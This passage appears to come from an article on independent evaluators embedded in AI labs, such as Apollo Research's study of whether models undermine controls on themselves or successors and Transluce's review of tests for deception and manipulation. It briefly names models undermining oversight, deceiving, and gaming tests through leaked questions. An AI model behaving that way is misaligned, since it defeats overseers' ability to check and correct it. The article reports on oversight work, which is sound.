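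The assignments are narrow. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, so readers should at least learn what the team could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation measure what they should, which is close to what a regulator would need.

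Access of this kind still depends on the companies' consent. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then committed to resident evaluators a few days later. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

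Resident evaluators could help with both designs by looking for leaked questions, counting private variants and comparing the tested system with the released one. Limits on what they publish cause fewer problems under caps, because an evaluator can report whether a system met each cap without revealing much that a competitor could use. A total score published alone would hide whether good results on one risk had offset poor results on another.
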